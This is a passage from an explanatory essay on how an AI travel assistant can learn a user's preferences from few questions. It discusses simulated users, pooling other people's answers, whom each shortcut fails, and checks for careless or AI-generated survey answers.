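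Developers also use proxies to test agents, and an unrealistic proxy can hide an agent's faults. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the user's role in customer-service tasks, a role language models usually simulate. The models were more cooperative than people, gave more information at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so agents succeeded more often with them. The models also rated the agents too highly.

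The distortion affects some users more than others. *Lost in Simulation* by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users were worst at standing in for speakers of African American and Indian English. Existing quality checks may not catch such problems. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that three test suites failed to detect a simulated user deliberately biased towards one agent, even though the bias changed the agents' rankings.

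### Asking many people a few questions each

The assistant can ask the traveller fewer questions by starting from what other travellers have told it. Abdel Haq and colleagues collected about ten choices each from 2,907 people. Ten choices reveal little about how one person weighs income against a longer life, but the combined answers were enough to estimate the typical tradeoff.

The standard way to combine one person's answers with everyone else's is a weighted average:

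estimate = w × her average + (1 − w) × everyone's average, where w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here *n* is the number of answers she has given, σ is the typical error in one answer, and τ is how much people typically differ from one another. Her own answers count more as she gives more of them, and less if they are noisy or people are much alike.

Suppose travellers would pay £50 on average to avoid an early flight, with a standard deviation of £20 between people. Suppose also that the error in any one answer has a standard deviation of £40. If the assistant asked 1,000 people once each, it could estimate the average to within about £3. After four answers from the traveller, *w* is one half. Her answers alone would give a typical error of £20, while the weighted average has a typical error of about £14 across all travellers. Without the other travellers' answers, the assistant would need eight answers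 from her to match that, so pooling saves four questions.

But pooling makes the estimate worse for people with unusual preferences. If she would really pay £130, the weighted average will be around £90, and the typical error will be £41 instead of £20. If preferences follow a bell curve, about 92% of travellers are close enough to the average for pooling to improve their estimates, and the other 8% get worse ones. The assistant could correct this by asking those people more questions, but it does not know in advance who they are.

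Pooling can also mean that an unusual person has to answer more questions. Suppose 80% of travellers share 16 of the 1,000 preference profiles, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 984. With well-chosen questions and perfect answers, the assistant would need about six answers on average instead of ten. It would need only about four from someone with a common profile, but about twelve from someone with a rare one, because it has to rule out the likely profiles first. If the assistant were limited to the average of six questions, it would be only about halfway to identifying a rare profile when it had to stop.

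These proportions are invented, but minorities are common in real data. In the life-story study, an average of 20% of people truly preferred the less popular life, so a default based on the majority would be wrong for them. Different people would be in the minority for different choices.

### What each substitute saves, and at whose expense

| Substitute | Questions saved | Accuracy | Who bears the errors |
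|---|---|---|---|
| Richer answers | One description can replace dozens of comparisons | As good as or better than written descriptions in five-minute tests; no comparison of final behaviour in the robot study | People who say little or have trouble speaking or typing |
| Behaviour | No questions at all, but some corrections come only after a mistake | Corrections can be informative; acceptance is weak evidence | People who don't notice mistakes or don't complain |
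| A proxy | One description replaced 20 comparisons, in a simulation | About 72% of comparisons right in that simulation; poor at telling real individuals apart | People unlike those the model expects |
| Pooling | Four of eight questions in the example | Better for most people, worse for a few | People with unusual preferences |

Proxies' errors are particularly uneven. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Averages hide these errors because the people affected are often a minority, and the system may never ask them a question that would reveal the mistake.

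Asking for richer answers seems the best place to start, because the information still comes from the person. The assistant could begin with pooled defaults, ask the traveller one open question, and use its remaining questions to check where her reply differs from the defaults. A proxy could help choose those questions without answering them for her. The assistant should also record which preferences she stated and which it inferred, so that it doesn't later mistake a guess for something she said.

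### Catching careless answers

With fewer questions, each careless answer does more harm, and careless answers can now come from a person's AI agent as well as from a person in a hurry. Abdel Haq and colleagues used three common checks: response times, attention checks and a repeated question. They excluded 696 of the 3,746 people who completed their first survey. About 85% of these had spent less than 30 seconds on at least one pair of life stories, each several paragraphs long. The other 15% had failed checks for AI use, such as a question that was invisible on the screen but could be found by a program reading the page.

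Even after these exclusions, 26% of people chose the other story when they saw the same pair again four weeks later. Some may have found the two lives about equally attractive, so a changed answer doesn't prove carelessness.

The system can record response times without asking more questions. But the cut-off has to suit the question, since 30 seconds is short for comparing two life stories and very long for choosing between two seats. Attention checks are clearer because an instruction such as "choose the third option" has a right answer, but they use up requests, as do other questions with known answers.

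Repeating a question also uses up a request, though it can make the system's estimate of a preference more reliable. One repeat is weak evidence of whether a particular person is answering carefully. Suppose a careful person gives the same answer both times in 90% of cases, a careless person does so in 50%, and one person in five is careless. Someone who changes her answer then has a 56% chance of being careless, so if a system discarded the answers of everyone who did this, 44% of those people would be careful. Someone who always presses "yes" would pass the check every time, unless the second version reversed the question, for example by asking whether she would mind an early flight instead of whether she would like one.

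A developer can estimate how common carelessness is by giving extra checks to a small random sample of users. If one user in 20 gets two extra questions, the average is a tenth of an extra question per user. To protect a particular decision, the assistant should repeat a question where a mistake would be expensive. Before buying a non-refundable ticket, for example, it could ask the traveller to choose her return date again without showing her the earlier answer. If the dates differ, she can correct the mistake before the purchase.
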